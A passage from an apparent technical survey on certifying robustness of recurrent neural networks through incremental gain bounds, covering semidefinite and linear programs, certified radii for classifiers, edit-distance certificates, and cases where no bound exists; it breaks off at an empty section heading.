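On the tank networks this lowered the bound by only 1.1% on average, from 0.8% for sequences of up to 10 steps to 1.3% for those of more than 50. The likely reason is that the formula for β gives 1 whenever a neuron's interval contains zero, which it does unless the neuron has a large bias. Only α then changes, and only slightly, rising from 0 to 0.07 for the interval [−2, 2]. For a single tanh neuron without a bias the restriction has no effect, because the worst case consists of small changes around zero, which the restriction still allows.

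The directed search also found only slightly smaller ratios when Hamelbeck and Schiffer confined it to inputs in [−1, 1], so the most sensitive inputs were probably already in that range. For short sequences, the ratios found by the search are close to the bound, so no method could have used the restriction to lower the bound much. They concluded that the improvement was too small to justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

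Restricting inputs to a smaller region can give a much smaller bound. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, applied local slopes to a feed-forward ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. When each pixel of one image could change by up to about 0.059, their bound was 6.75, compared with 14.38 for all inputs. A ReLU neuron whose argument stays positive throughout the region has slope exactly 1, and one whose argument stays negative has slope 0. For these neurons the constraint is an equation, so its multiplier can have either sign. In their tests on random tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the region grew. The range [−1, 1] for every inflow at every second is a large region by comparison.

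The recurrent equivalent of their experiment would use a small region around one recorded sequence. Each neuron would have a different slope interval at each step, and the unrolled program can use all of them. A fixed range for all inputs doesn't require unrolling. If every input and state lies in [−1, 1], one slope interval per neuron is valid at every step, so the length-independent LMI can use it with a single P and Λ. Chu's bound for inputs of small norm also doesn't require a fixed sequence length.

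### The unrolled bound is never worse

A length-independent certificate always gives a feasible point of the unrolled program, provided that both use the same outputs and treat the initial state in the same way. Take the ℓ2 norm of the whole output sequence and a fixed initial state, and suppose that P, Λ and γ satisfy the length-independent LMI. Then for all vectors Δx_{t−1}, Δx_t and Δu_t,

```
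|W_yΔx_t|² − γ²|Δu_t|² + 2Δx_tᵀΛ(WΔx_{t−1} + UΔu_t − Δx_t)
    ≤ V(Δx_{t−1}) − V(Δx_t)
```

Summing these inequalities over t = 1 to N gives, on the left, the quadratic form of the unrolled LMI with Λ_t = Λ at every step and ρ = γ². The right sides add up to V(Δx₀) − V(Δx_N), which is at most zero because Δx₀ = 0. The form is therefore nonpositive for all vectors, including those that no network could produce, as the unrolled LMI requires. So ρ = γ² is feasible, and the optimal ρ is at most γ².

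If the two initial states may differ, the same proof works with the extra constraint P ⪯ γ²I, since V(Δx₀) is then at most γ²|Δx₀|². If only the last output matters, dropping the earlier output terms makes the left side smaller, so the certificate remains feasible.

In that last case, however, the whole-sequence certificate is a poor competitor. A length-independent program can also bound single outputs. Remove the output term from the dissipation inequality and require W_yᵀW_y ⪯ P instead. With a fixed initial state, summing over time gives

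```
|Δy_N|² ≤ V(Δx_N) ≤ γ²(|Δu₁|² + … + |Δu_N|²)    for every N
```

For the neuron x⁺ = ReLU(−0.9x + u) with output x⁺, this program returns 1/√0.19, or about 2.29, while the whole-sequence bound is 10. The unrolled programs are exact for this neuron, and their values approach these limits from below:

| Steps | Whole output sequence | Last output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.74 | 2.15 |
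| 100 | 9.65 | 2.29 |
| Any number | 10 | 2.29 |

Unrolling this neuron for 100 steps therefore improves the whole-sequence bound by 3.5% and barely changes the last-output bound. The bound depends much more on which output is considered than on which of the two methods is used. Unrolling may help more in larger networks, because the multipliers can differ from step to step.

### Size and sparsity

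For a network with 256 states and 3 inputs, unrolled for 100 steps, the stacked vector has 300 + 256 · 101 = 26,156 entries, and the matrix has the same number of rows. The matrix in the length-independent LMI for the same network has 515 rows. The unrolled program has fewer unknowns, 25,601 compared with 33,153, because it has no P. But one dense copy of its matrix takes about 5.5 gigabytes, and factorising it takes roughly 130,000 times as many operations as factorising the smaller one. Bounding every output with RNN-SDP requires solving 100 such programs of increasing size.

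Most of the matrix is zero, though. In the two-step example, x₂ shares nonzero blocks only with x₁ and u₂. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, exploit the same pattern in feed-forward networks. They use a theorem that a matrix whose nonzero entries form a chain of overlapping blocks is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices, each confined to one block. Replacing the large constraint with many small ones therefore leaves the optimal bound unchanged.

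In the unrolled network, each block covers one step, with its old state, new state and input. For the network above, that makes 100 blocks of 515 rows, each the same size as the length-independent LMI. Neighbouring blocks overlap in one state, and the theorem allows any quadratic term in that state to be moved from one block to the next. Adding −Δx_tᵀP_tΔx_t to one block and +Δx_tᵀP_tΔx_t to the other turns each block into a dissipation inequality whose storage matrix may differ from step to step. The length-independent program is the special case in which P_t and Λ_t do not vary with t.

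Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, reach a similar layer-by-layer program through dynamic programming. They start at the output with the function V_N = |Δy_N|² and work backwards, asking of each earlier function that it be at least as large as the next one after the layer has acted. If these functions could be arbitrary functions of both trajectories, the method would give the exact Lipschitz constant. Restricting them to quadratic functions of the difference gives one small LMI per layer, and a bound that may be loose. Their networks receive all their input at the first layer. In a recurrent network new input arrives at each step, so the condition becomes

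```
V_t(Δx_t) ≤ V_{t−1}(Δx_{t−1}) + ρ|Δu_t|²
```

starting from V₀ = ρ|Δx₀|². Chaining the inequalities from the last step back to the first gives the RNN-SDP bound.

The small blocks add many unknowns, about 3.3 million in the example if each of the 99 overlaps has a full storage matrix. Diagonal matrices would reduce this to about 25,000 but might loosen the bound. Xue and colleagues measured the trade-off on random feed-forward networks with 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The sparse program was much faster than the original on networks deeper than about 20 layers, but not always on those with 10 or fewer, where setting up the extra constraints took more time than it saved. A network unrolled for 100 steps is deep enough to favour the sparse program. They also report that coupling neighbouring neurons improves the bounds by at least a factor of ten, but they acknowledge in a footnote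 that only the uncoupled version certifies a Lipschitz constant in general.

### Interval bounds on Clarke gradients

A different method for short sequences uses derivatives instead of quadratic constraints. Because ReLU has no derivative at zero, the method uses the Clarke gradient. At a given point, this is the set of all limits of ordinary gradients at differentiable points approaching that point, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke gradient is the interval [0, 1]. Where a function is continuously differentiable, the set contains only the ordinary gradient. For a function with several outputs, Jacobian matrices replace gradients. The largest norm of any matrix in these sets over a box of inputs bounds the function's Lipschitz constant on that box.

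*Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Guo, Li and Farjudian, 2023) bounds these gradients with interval arithmetic, which computes a range guaranteed to contain the result of each operation. The algorithm repeatedly bisects the input region to find where the gradient is largest. It returns a certified estimate of the Lipschitz constant and, unlike a semidefinite bound, locates the part of the region where the network is least robust.

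The approximate cosine from the previous section, y = tanh(u + 1) − tanh(u − 1) − 0.5, shows how bisection can tighten a bound. Its gradient is the difference of the two neurons' slopes at the same u. The semidefinite program with diagonal multipliers and slopes in [0, 1] gives a bound of 1, because its constraints allow one neuron to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0. Interval arithmetic also uses the biases, which the global semidefinite program does not. For u between 0 and 2, it gives a bound of 0.99 on the whole range. Cutting the range into pieces of width 1/8 lowers the bound to 0.945, and with finer pieces the bound approaches the true value of about 0.93.

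Bisection does not remove every error. The ReLU network y = φ(u) − φ(−u) returns u, so its gain is 1. Because both neurons switch at u = 0, every piece containing zero gives the range [0, 1] for both slopes. These ranges allow the slopes to sum to 2 however small the piece is, so the bound stays at 2, the same as the semidefinite bound.

The number of pieces is the main limit for recurrent networks. A sequence of 100 steps with three inputs has 300 coordinates, and halving the range of each one produces about 2 × 10⁹⁰ pieces. An algorithm can discard pieces whose upper bound is below a known gradient, but it may still have to examine very many. Hamelbeck and Schiffer consider the method most valuable for short sequences with few inputs, and note that it assumes a fixed initial state. For larger feed-forward networks, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) bound the Clarke Jacobian by propagating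 linear bounds through the layers, which takes less computation. They measure input and output changes by the largest entry instead of the ℓ2 norm, so their constants can't be compared directly with the semidefinite bounds.

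## What a gain bound guarantees for classifiers and predictors

An incremental gain bound γ limits the total change in a network's outputs for a given change in its inputs. For a predictor such as the water-tank network, this is a usable guarantee by itself. For a classifier, one more step converts the bound into a certified radius, the size of input change below which the label cannot change. Both guarantees depend on how the input change is spread over time, and for some tasks a different certificate from the same family gives a much stronger guarantee.

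### Forecasts

Suppose sensor errors change the input sequence by Δu while the initial state stays the same. Dividing the gain inequality ‖Δy‖_T² ≤ γ²‖Δu‖_T² by the number of steps and taking square roots shows that the root-mean-square change in the forecasts is at most γ times the root-mean-square sensor error. If γ = 10 and a single sensor is off by 0.01 at every step, the root-mean-square change in the forecasts is at most 0.1, however long the network runs.

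A single forecast can move further. Over 100 steps those errors have norm 0.1, so the output changes have norm at most 1, and the inequality allows one forecast to move by 1 if the others don't change. But it limits how many forecasts can move far. If k of them move by at least τ, then kτ² ≤ γ²‖Δu‖², so at most four of the 100 can move by 0.5 or more.

A gain bound does not measure how accurate the forecasts are. By the triangle inequality, the error with faulty sensors is at most the error with perfect sensors plus γ‖Δu‖, so γ limits only the error that the faults add. A network that always predicts the same level has γ = 0 but is useless. Manchester and colleagues therefore plot test error against sensitivity to compare models on vibration data from an F-16 aircraft. On that data, recurrent equilibrium networks combined low error and low sensitivity better than LSTMs or ordinary recurrent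 networks did.

### The certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest. Let m be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If an input change moves the vector of scores by Δy, the gap between classes i and j changes by

```
|Δy_i − Δy_j| ≤ √2 |Δy| ≤ √2 γ ‖Δu‖
```

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and √2 is the length of a vector with entries 1 and −1. The label can change only if some rival closes a gap of at least m, so it stays the same whenever

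```
‖Δu‖ < m / (√2 γ)
```

If the bearing classifier gives "worn" a score of 3.1 and "sound" a score of 1.7, and γ = 10, the certified radius is 1.4/(10√2), or about 0.099. Brau and colleagues generalize this radius to other norms. For example, the factor √2 becomes 2 when the norm of both inputs and scores is their largest absolute entry.

Bounding the gain of the score difference y_i − y_j directly often gives a larger radius. This only requires replacing W_y with the difference of two of its rows, and the resulting bound γ_ij is never larger than √2γ. The radius is then the smallest value of (y_i − y_j)/γ_ij over the other classes j. With ten classes, there are 45 semidefinite programs to solve, but each is solved only once.

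Neither the margin nor the gain measures robustness on its own, because doubling W_y doubles both without changing the labels or the radius. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary image classifier with a margin of 10.2 on one photograph, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. A network built to have Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

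The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If the classifier mislabels a recording, it gives the same wrong label to every input in the certified ball. The usual summary is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the network labels correctly and whose certified radius exceeds a chosen ε.

The radius is inversely proportional to γ, so underestimating γ makes the radius too large and the guarantee false. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one published certifier for feed-forward networks. Exploitable flaws let a model pass as robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also warn that the power method approaches the norm of a matrix from below, so stopping it early inflates the radius. Stopping a semidefinite program early at a feasible point is safe, because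 γ is still an upper bound on the gain.

### Longer sequences

The bound γ holds for any length, but it limits the total perturbation. If each of T scalar readings may change by up to δ, the change can have norm δ√T, and the certificate requires

```
δ < m / (√2 γ √T)
```

The guaranteed size per step shrinks as 1/√T.

For example, a classifier might compare the final state of the network x⁺ = φ(−0.9x + u), where φ is ReLU, with a threshold at distance 1. It has only one score, so the factor √2 drops out. With a gain of 10, the input can change by a total of up to 0.1 in ℓ2 norm without crossing the threshold. Spread evenly, that is 0.01 per step over 100 steps and 0.001 per step over 10,000.

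Changes of size δ at every step move the network's state by at most δ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10δ, so a change of 0.1 per step is safe at every sequence length. The certificate is too conservative by a factor of 10 at 100 steps and 100 at 10,000. This is partly because it counts changes in all the outputs when only the last one matters. The rest comes from the ℓ2 norm, which allows an adversary to concentrate the whole perturbation in the last few steps, where it has the most effect.

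A classifier that averages its scores over the whole sequence avoids this loss. The average score changes by at most the root-mean-square change in the scores, which is at most γδ. With γ = 10 and a threshold at distance 1 from the average score, the whole-sequence bound guarantees that input perturbations smaller than 0.1 per step cannot change the decision, whatever the sequence length.

### Bounds on the last output and on the peak

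For decisions based on the final state, a small change to the LMI gives better certificates. For the basic network, choose a number α with 0 < α ≤ 1 and require

```
[ −αP      WᵀΛ       0   ]
[  ΛW    P − 2Λ     ΛU   ]  ⪯ 0,      W_yᵀW_y ⪯ P
[  0      UᵀΛ      −μI   ]
```

The earlier derivation, without the output term, now gives

```
V(Δx⁺) ≤ α V(Δx) + μ|Δu|²,     |Δy|² ≤ V(Δx⁺)
```

When α = 1, this is the previous section's length-independent bound on single outputs, and its gain is √μ. In the example, μ = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and the gain is 2.29, so the total allowance rises from 0.1 to 0.436.

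With α < 1, old differences lose weight at every step. If no input change exceeds δ, then V can never rise above μδ²/(1 − α), because at that level the decay cancels the largest possible addition. Every output therefore moves by at most

```
δ √(μ / (1 − α))
```

This is a peak bound. In the example, α = 0.9 and μ = 10 bound the peak gain by √(10/0.1) = 10, which is exact. The product αP is not linear when α and P are both unknown, so one fixes α, minimises μ, and repeats for other values of α. In the example, α = 0.85 would give a bound of 11.9 and α = 0.95 would give 11.6.

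| Certificate | Inequality for the example | Gain | Allowed per step, T = 100 | Allowed per step, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | V⁺ ≤ V + 100Δu² − Δy² | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Last output | V⁺ ≤ V + 5.26Δu² | 2.29 | 0.0436 | 0.00436 |
| Peak | V⁺ ≤ 0.9V + 10Δu² | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The peak bound suits persistent errors, such as a constant sensor offset, and alarms that may go off at any step. The last-output bound is better for brief disturbances. For a click that alters one sample of a recording, it allows a size of up to 0.43, compared with only 0.1 under the peak bound. It also allows larger disturbances per step when the sequence is shorter than 19 steps. The whole-sequence bound remains the natural choice when every forecast in a sequence matters, and for averaged scores.

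Peak guarantees for recurrent classifiers do not require a semidefinite program. In *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022) study a robot that identifies its surroundings from a sequence of images. They assume that each step multiplies state differences by at most λ < 1 and input differences by at most κ. The final state then moves by at most κδ/(1 − λ), which is again 10δ for the example.

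Liu and colleagues also bound the change in the class probabilities, but their constant is too small for more than four classes. They take the Lipschitz constant of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, to be 1/√c for c classes, which is about 0.32 for ten classes. But softmax has a local gain of 1/2 when two classes have probability 1/2 each and the rest have almost none. The certified radius avoids this problem by using the scores directly, which is enough because softmax never changes which class ranks first.

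The assumption that every step shrinks the ordinary distance is also restrictive. The earlier two-neuron chain, x₁⁺ = φ(4x₂) and x₂⁺ = φ(u), violates it but satisfies the LMI. However, the best peak bound from the LMI is 8, twice the true peak gain of 4, because a single decay rate α has to cover a difference that first grows and then vanishes.

### Linear programs for sums and maxima

If the largest entry or the sum of absolute values measures the changes, Miller's linear programs for nonnegative matrices can replace semidefinite ones. Write abs(Δx) for the vector of absolute differences and **1** for a vector of ones. For a basic network with nonnegative weights, slopes in [0,1] and output y = W_y x,

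```
abs(Δx⁺) ≤ W abs(Δx) + U abs(Δu)
```

holds entry by entry. To bound the incremental ℓ∞ gain, look for a positive vector q and the smallest η with

```
W q + U 1 ≤ q,     W_y q ≤ η 1
```

If every input entry changes by at most δ and the initial states agree, then abs(Δx) ≤ δq at every step. It holds at the start, and the first inequality carries it from each step to the next. No output entry can then move by more than ηδ. For the incremental ℓ1 gain, look instead for a positive vector p and the smallest γ₁ with

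```
Wᵀp + W_yᵀ1 ≤ p,     Uᵀp ≤ γ₁ 1
```

The storage function here is pᵀabs(Δx). Summing over time shows that the total absolute change in the outputs is at most γ₁ times the total absolute change in the inputs.

Miller uses a supply chain to interpret the two gains. The ℓ1 gain concerns the surplus or shortage that accumulates over time, and the ℓ∞ gain concerns the largest discrepancy at any moment. In the population model from the earlier section, input noise of up to 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.51 from its resting value of 0.82. Twenty simulated runs stayed within that range after the initial transient.

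The positivity assumption matters because the entrywise inequality is false when W has negative entries. Replacing every weight by its absolute value repairs it for any network, at the cost of ignoring cancellation. Sometimes that costs nothing. For the neuron with weight −0.9, the program returns q = η = 10, which is exact, and for the chain it returns 4, half the quadratic peak bound. But consider

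```
W = [  0.6  0.6 ]
    [ −0.6  0.6 ]
```

This matrix has norm 0.85, so choosing P = Λ = I proves that the incremental gain is finite. When its entries are replaced by their absolute values, each row sums to 1.2, so no suitable q exists. For a trained network, it makes sense to try both methods and keep the smaller peak bound.

### Certified accuracy in practice

No paper appears to report a certified accuracy for a trained recurrent classifier based on a semidefinite gain bound. Calculating one would only require solving the semidefinite program once, running the network on each test sequence, and counting the correct labels with margin m > √2γε. Revay and colleagues tested their bounds on predictors, which have no margins, as did Hamelbeck and Schiffer.

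The nearest case uses a convolutional network, whose layers have a finite memory and no feedback. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, trained such networks to sort heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five types. Their parameterisation satisfies LMIs of the same kind by construction, so the designer can choose the Lipschitz bound in advance. Averaged over five networks, they obtained:

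| Training | Test accuracy | Certified upper bound | Lower bound found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 94.9% | 147 | 28.3 |
| Bound set to 50 | 94.7% | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| Bound set to 10 | 90.0% | 9.85 | 4.06 |
| Bound set to 5 | 84.8% | 4.99 | 2.20 |

Reducing the bound from 147 to 45.3 lowered accuracy very little, but reducing it to 4.99 lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. Pauli and colleagues also tested the networks on adversarial inputs, and those trained with bounds of 10 and 50 kept more of their accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. This result covers only one attack, whereas a certified accuracy would cover all of them. Certified accuracy can't be calculated from the table, because a network with a smaller Lipschitz bound may also have smaller margins.

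There is a certified recurrent classifier for text, but it is linear apart from the final threshold. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trained it to flag toxic comments from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. The certificate covers every change of at most δ in each coordinate of each embedding. It uses interval arithmetic and needs no semidefinite program. If the absolute values in each row of the state matrix A sum to less than 1, the possible error in the state stays below

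```
δ ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞)
```

at every length, where B is the input matrix and ‖·‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. This is the ℓ∞ program with all entries of q equal. Penalising larger row sums during training raised the certified fraction of correctly classified comments from 41% to 59%. Certified accuracy would be lower, since it also counts the misclassified comments in the denominator.

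The row-sum condition is only sufficient, although Thapliyal calls a row sum of 1 the exact threshold for certification. For example, the two-neuron chain without its activations has a row sum of 4, yet its state never moves by more than 4δ. The proofs do not extend to the larger detector of harmful prompts in the same paper. On that task, a plain logistic regression on averaged embeddings did at least as well on every detection measure.

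### One constant for every input

Lipschitz certificates are often criticized because a global constant does not depend on where an input lies. In the example network, an input held at 1.9 brings the state to 1, and in a long sequence a change of norm 0.436 is enough to raise the final state to a threshold at 2. An input held at −5 gives a state of 0, and raising it to a threshold at 1 takes a change of norm at least 6. Each state is 1 away from its threshold, so the last-output certificate gives both inputs the same radius, 0.436. This radius is exact for the first input and about 14 times too small for the second.

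A local bound would reflect the difference. Around the input −5, the ReLU stays off for every change smaller than 5, so the local Lipschitz constant is zero. But a local bound requires solving a new semidefinite program for each recording, while a single global γ applies to all recordings and requires only one run of the network for each. Local bounds also help little when the region is large, as in the water-tank test.

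Training can also reduce the loss. With two classes, if the score difference has Lipschitz constant 1, its absolute value is at most the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that the two are equal near the boundary if the gradient has norm exactly 1 there, so the score difference gives the distance, unlike the ReLU output at input −5. They add that a tighter estimate of the constant does not by itself give useful radii if training has left the boundary close to the examples. Many training methods therefore penalise any example whose margin is below √2Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε the desired radius.

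### Text and edit distance

Text consists of discrete symbols and has no fixed length, so the usual Lipschitz constant does not directly apply, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes. One can embed the symbols as vectors and certify a ball around them, but if its radius is less than the smallest distance between two embeddings, the ball contains no other text.

Replacements still fit the ℓ2 framework, though awkwardly. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, replacing k characters changes the input by √(2k), and the certificate covers every such replacement if m > 2γ√k. Insertions are worse because one extra character at the start of a text shifts all the others. This can change the input by about √(2T), although a reader would hardly notice the insertion.

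Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, replace the norm with the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Between layers, where the symbols have become real vectors, they use a related distance in which deleting a vector adds its norm to the distance. They bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer in these distances, multiply the bounds, and divide the margin by the product. The result, rounded down, is the number of edits that cannot change the label. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, their classifier reached a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

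Abad Rocamora and colleagues treat convolutional classifiers, but the storage function gives recurrent networks a bound for insertions too. Insert a symbol that takes the state from x to x′, and let k ≥ 1 symbols follow it. From then on, the edited run reads the same symbols as the original, one step later. Comparing the runs with that delay, the input difference is zero at every remaining step, and the inequality for the peak bound gives

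```
|Δy|² ≤ αᵏ V(x′ − x)
```

for the final scores. In a tanh network every state entry lies between −1 and 1 (if the initial state does), so V(x′ − x) has a known maximum. With α = 0.9, fifty further symbols reduce the right side by 99.5%. An insertion near the end of the text gets almost no such reduction, so the margin has to absorb nearly the whole jump from x to x′.

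## How loose the bounds are, and what it means when none is found

A valid bound can still be far above the true incremental gain. In the extreme case, the semidefinite program has no solution, even though the network's gain may be modest. The program may also have no solution because the gain is infinite, in which case no method could find a bound.

### Slopes that change freely

The linear matrix inequality (LMI) for the gain covers much more than the network it comes from. Consider the linear system

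```
Δx⁺ = S_t (W Δx + U Δu)
```

where S_t is any diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and may change at every step. Suppose that P, Λ and γ satisfy the LMI for the basic network, and set Δw = S_tΔv. Neuron i then contributes the multiplier term

```
2λᵢ sᵢ (1 − sᵢ) Δvᵢ²  ≥  0
```

so the earlier dissipation inequality holds for this choice of slopes, with the same P as for any other choice. The sum over time does not require the slopes to stay the same from step to step. Hence γ bounds the gain of every such system, and a single quadratic storage function has to work for all of them.

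This argument does not involve the biases, so γ also holds for the worst biases. For ReLU, it even holds for biases that change over time. If a neuron's pre-activation differs by Δv > 0 between two trajectories, a bias that puts the lower value at −(1 − s)Δv and the higher one at sΔv makes the outputs differ by sΔv, which gives the neuron the slope s. If we could reset every bias at every step, we could therefore produce any sequence of slopes.

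If the rows of U are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as neurons, adding the same input to both trajectories can shift each neuron's argument by any desired amount. For such a ReLU network, the true gain equals the worst gain over all slope sequences, so ignoring the biases does not loosen the bound. Most trained networks have many more neurons than inputs, so this result does not apply to them.

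### Losses from the quadratic storage function

Even if every sequence of slopes could occur, the LMI might still overestimate the gain or find no bound. Consider the network

```
x₁⁺ = 0.9 max(x₁, x₂)  + u₁
x₂⁺ = 0.9 max(x₁, −x₂) + u₂
y   = x
```

It fits the feedback form because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). For two trajectories with the same input, the differences obey

```
Δx₁⁺ = 0.9 (s Δx₁ + (1 − s) Δx₂)
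Δx₂⁺ = 0.9 (r Δx₁ − (1 − r) Δx₂)
```

with s and r between 0 and 1. Neither new difference can exceed 0.9 times the larger of the old ones in absolute value. The larger difference therefore shrinks by at least 10% per step, whatever the slopes, and adding the inputs back gives an incremental gain of at most 10√2, or about 14.1.

But no quadratic storage function can prove this. Let P have diagonal entries p₁ and p₂ and off-diagonal entry q. With s = r = 1, the difference (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.9), and with s = r = 0, the difference (0, 1) becomes (0.9, −0.9). The storage function has to decrease in both cases:

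```
0.81 (p₁ + 2q + p₂) < p₁
0.81 (p₁ − 2q + p₂) < p₂
```

Adding the two inequalities gives 1.62(p₁ + p₂) < p₁ + p₂, which is impossible for positive p₁ and p₂. The program finds no bound, and the shape of the storage function is the only reason.

Diagonal multipliers can add a further loss, such as the difference between 1.2528 and 1.1817 in the earlier three-neuron example.

### A network with gain 1.5 and no bound

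Take the network

```
x⁺ = 0.6 (ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v)),   v = x + u,   y = x
```

Since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v, this is the linear system x⁺ = 0.6(x + u). Its gain is 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5, which a constant input approaches as the run gets longer.

The LMI is nevertheless infeasible because it allows both ReLUs to have slope 1 at once. The difference system is then Δx⁺ = 1.2(Δx + Δu), which grows by 20% per step. In the actual network the two slopes always add up to 1 because the biases are zero, but the LMI does not contain the biases.

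Now add a bias of 1 to both ReLUs:

```
x⁺ = 0.6 (ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(−v + 1))
```

For v between −1 and 1, both ReLUs are active and x⁺ = 1.2(x + u). With zero input, any small nonzero state grows until it settles at 1.5 or −1.5, depending on its sign. Two tiny impulses of opposite sign therefore produce outputs that end up 3 apart and stay there, so this network has no finite incremental gain. It has the same weights and the same LMI as the original network, so any certificate for the original would also certify this one, and no such certificate can exist.

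The failure does not come out of nowhere. If we replace 0.6 with a smaller weight c, the true gain without biases is c/(1 − c), while the program returns 2c/(1 − 2c):

| c | True gain | Bound from the LMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.49 | 0.96 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | none |

Just below c = 0.5 the bound exists but is enormous, and rounding errors could easily lead a solver to report that there is none.

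### A network with no finite gain

Compare the single neuron

```
x⁺ = tanh(1.2x + u),   y = x,   x₀ = 0
```

Near zero this is approximately x⁺ = 1.2x + u, so small states grow. Any positive impulse at the first step sends the state to about +0.66, where x = tanh(1.2x), and any negative one sends it to about −0.66. Impulses of +10⁻⁶ and −10⁻⁶ produce states more than 1 apart within 80 steps. Because the states then stay apart, the ratio of output change to input change grows without limit as the sequence lengthens, so there is no length-independent bound for any method to find.

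An infinite incremental gain is not necessarily a defect. The neuron is a one-bit memory. A pulse of size 1 against its current sign flips the sign, but a pulse of size 0.5 does not, and without further input the neuron keeps its sign forever. Any network that must store information indefinitely has an infinite incremental gain if a small input change can alter the stored information and the output depends on that information.

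Adding a bias does not help if all inputs are allowed, since a constant input can cancel it. Restricting the inputs may. With a bias of 2 and inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the state starts at zero and never becomes negative, so the argument of tanh is always at least 1.5. The slope there is at most 0.181. Local slope limits of the kind that Hashemi and colleagues use for feed-forward networks then give

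```
0.181 / (1 − 1.2 · 0.181) ≈ 0.23
```

as a bound for every sequence length.

### Distinguishing the two cases

A solver reports "infeasible" for both the ReLU pair and the tanh neuron. One cheap check explains some failures. Setting some slopes to 1 and the others to 0 amounts to deleting neurons from W, so if W, or any square block of W that belongs to a subset of neurons, has an eigenvalue above 1 in magnitude, some allowed slopes make differences grow. For example,

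```
W = [ 1.5  −1   ]
    [ 1    −0.5 ]
```

has only the eigenvalue 0.5, but the first neuron on its own has a recurrent weight of 1.5. If an input saturates the second neuron of a tanh network and holds the first near zero, differences in the first neuron grow by about 50% per step. One still has to check that the network's inputs and biases allow this.

A more systematic approach uses the dual of the LMI, a second set of matrix conditions that has a solution exactly when the original has none. In *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems*, Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2024) study absolute stability, which means that the state converges to zero without input for every activation in a slope class. If the matrix in the dual solution has rank one, it equals hhᵀ for some vector h, which contains a nonzero state and the activation outputs at that state.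 Gyotoku and colleagues prove that connecting the resulting input-output points with straight lines gives an activation in the slope class that makes this state an equilibrium.

The continuous-time example has two states and four neurons. With the extracted activation, a trajectory that starts at (−0.5, −0.5) converges to zero, but one that starts at about (0.73, 1.57) stays at that point.

Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025) extend the result to discrete time in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*. In discrete time, the dual conditions only imply that the next state is h₁ or −h₁, where h₁ is the state part of h, so they add a sign condition to exclude −h₁. If the dual solution has a higher rank, their theorem gives no conclusion.

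An extracted activation shows that no certificate can be valid for the whole slope class, whatever its storage function. If the network with that activation has two equilibria with different outputs under the same input, it has no incremental gain bound either. But the extracted activation may differ from the network's own. For the ReLU pair, the state 1 and the activation outputs 5/6 and −5/6 satisfy the discrete-time conditions, and the activation φ(v) = 5v/6 turns the network into x⁺ = x when there is no input. For the tanh neuron, the state 1 and an activation with φ(1.2) = 1 satisfy the conditions. The method therefore finds a destabilising activation in both cases, although the ReLU pair has gain 1.5 with its own activation.

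Telling these two cases apart requires running the networks. For the tanh neuron, tiny input changes can move the last state by 9.2 times their norm after 10 steps and by about 13,700 times after 50. For the ReLU pair, the factor never exceeds 1.5. Growth like the tanh neuron's is strong evidence that the gain is infinite, and an unstable equilibrium can prove it. A factor that levels off is weaker evidence of a finite gain, since a worse pair of inputs may exist.

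### Lower bounds from gradient ascent

The usual search for a lower bound looks for two input sequences that maximise

```
‖yᵃ − yᵇ‖_T / ‖uᵃ − uᵇ‖_T
```

The program runs the network on both inputs, computes the gradient of the ratio by backpropagation, adjusts both inputs, and repeats. In their 2021 experiments, Revay and colleagues also let the search vary the trajectories' shared initial state. The search can get stuck if every ReLU in the network is off on both trajectories, because the outputs then do not change and the gradient is zero, however sensitive the network is to other inputs. The largest ratio the search can find also depends on the length T. For the neuron x⁺ = ReLU(−0.9x + u), whose gain is 10, no pair of ten-step inputs has a ratio above 4.74.

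If the search returns 8 and the semidefinite program returns 10, the bound is at most 25% too high and the search result at most 20% too low. If the gap is large, either number may be far off. For the ReLU pair with c = 0.4, a good search would find 0.67 while the bound is 4, and the gap would come from the loose bound. For the ReLU neuron over ten steps, the bound of 10 would be exact, but a good search would find only 4.74.

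### Tests on trained networks

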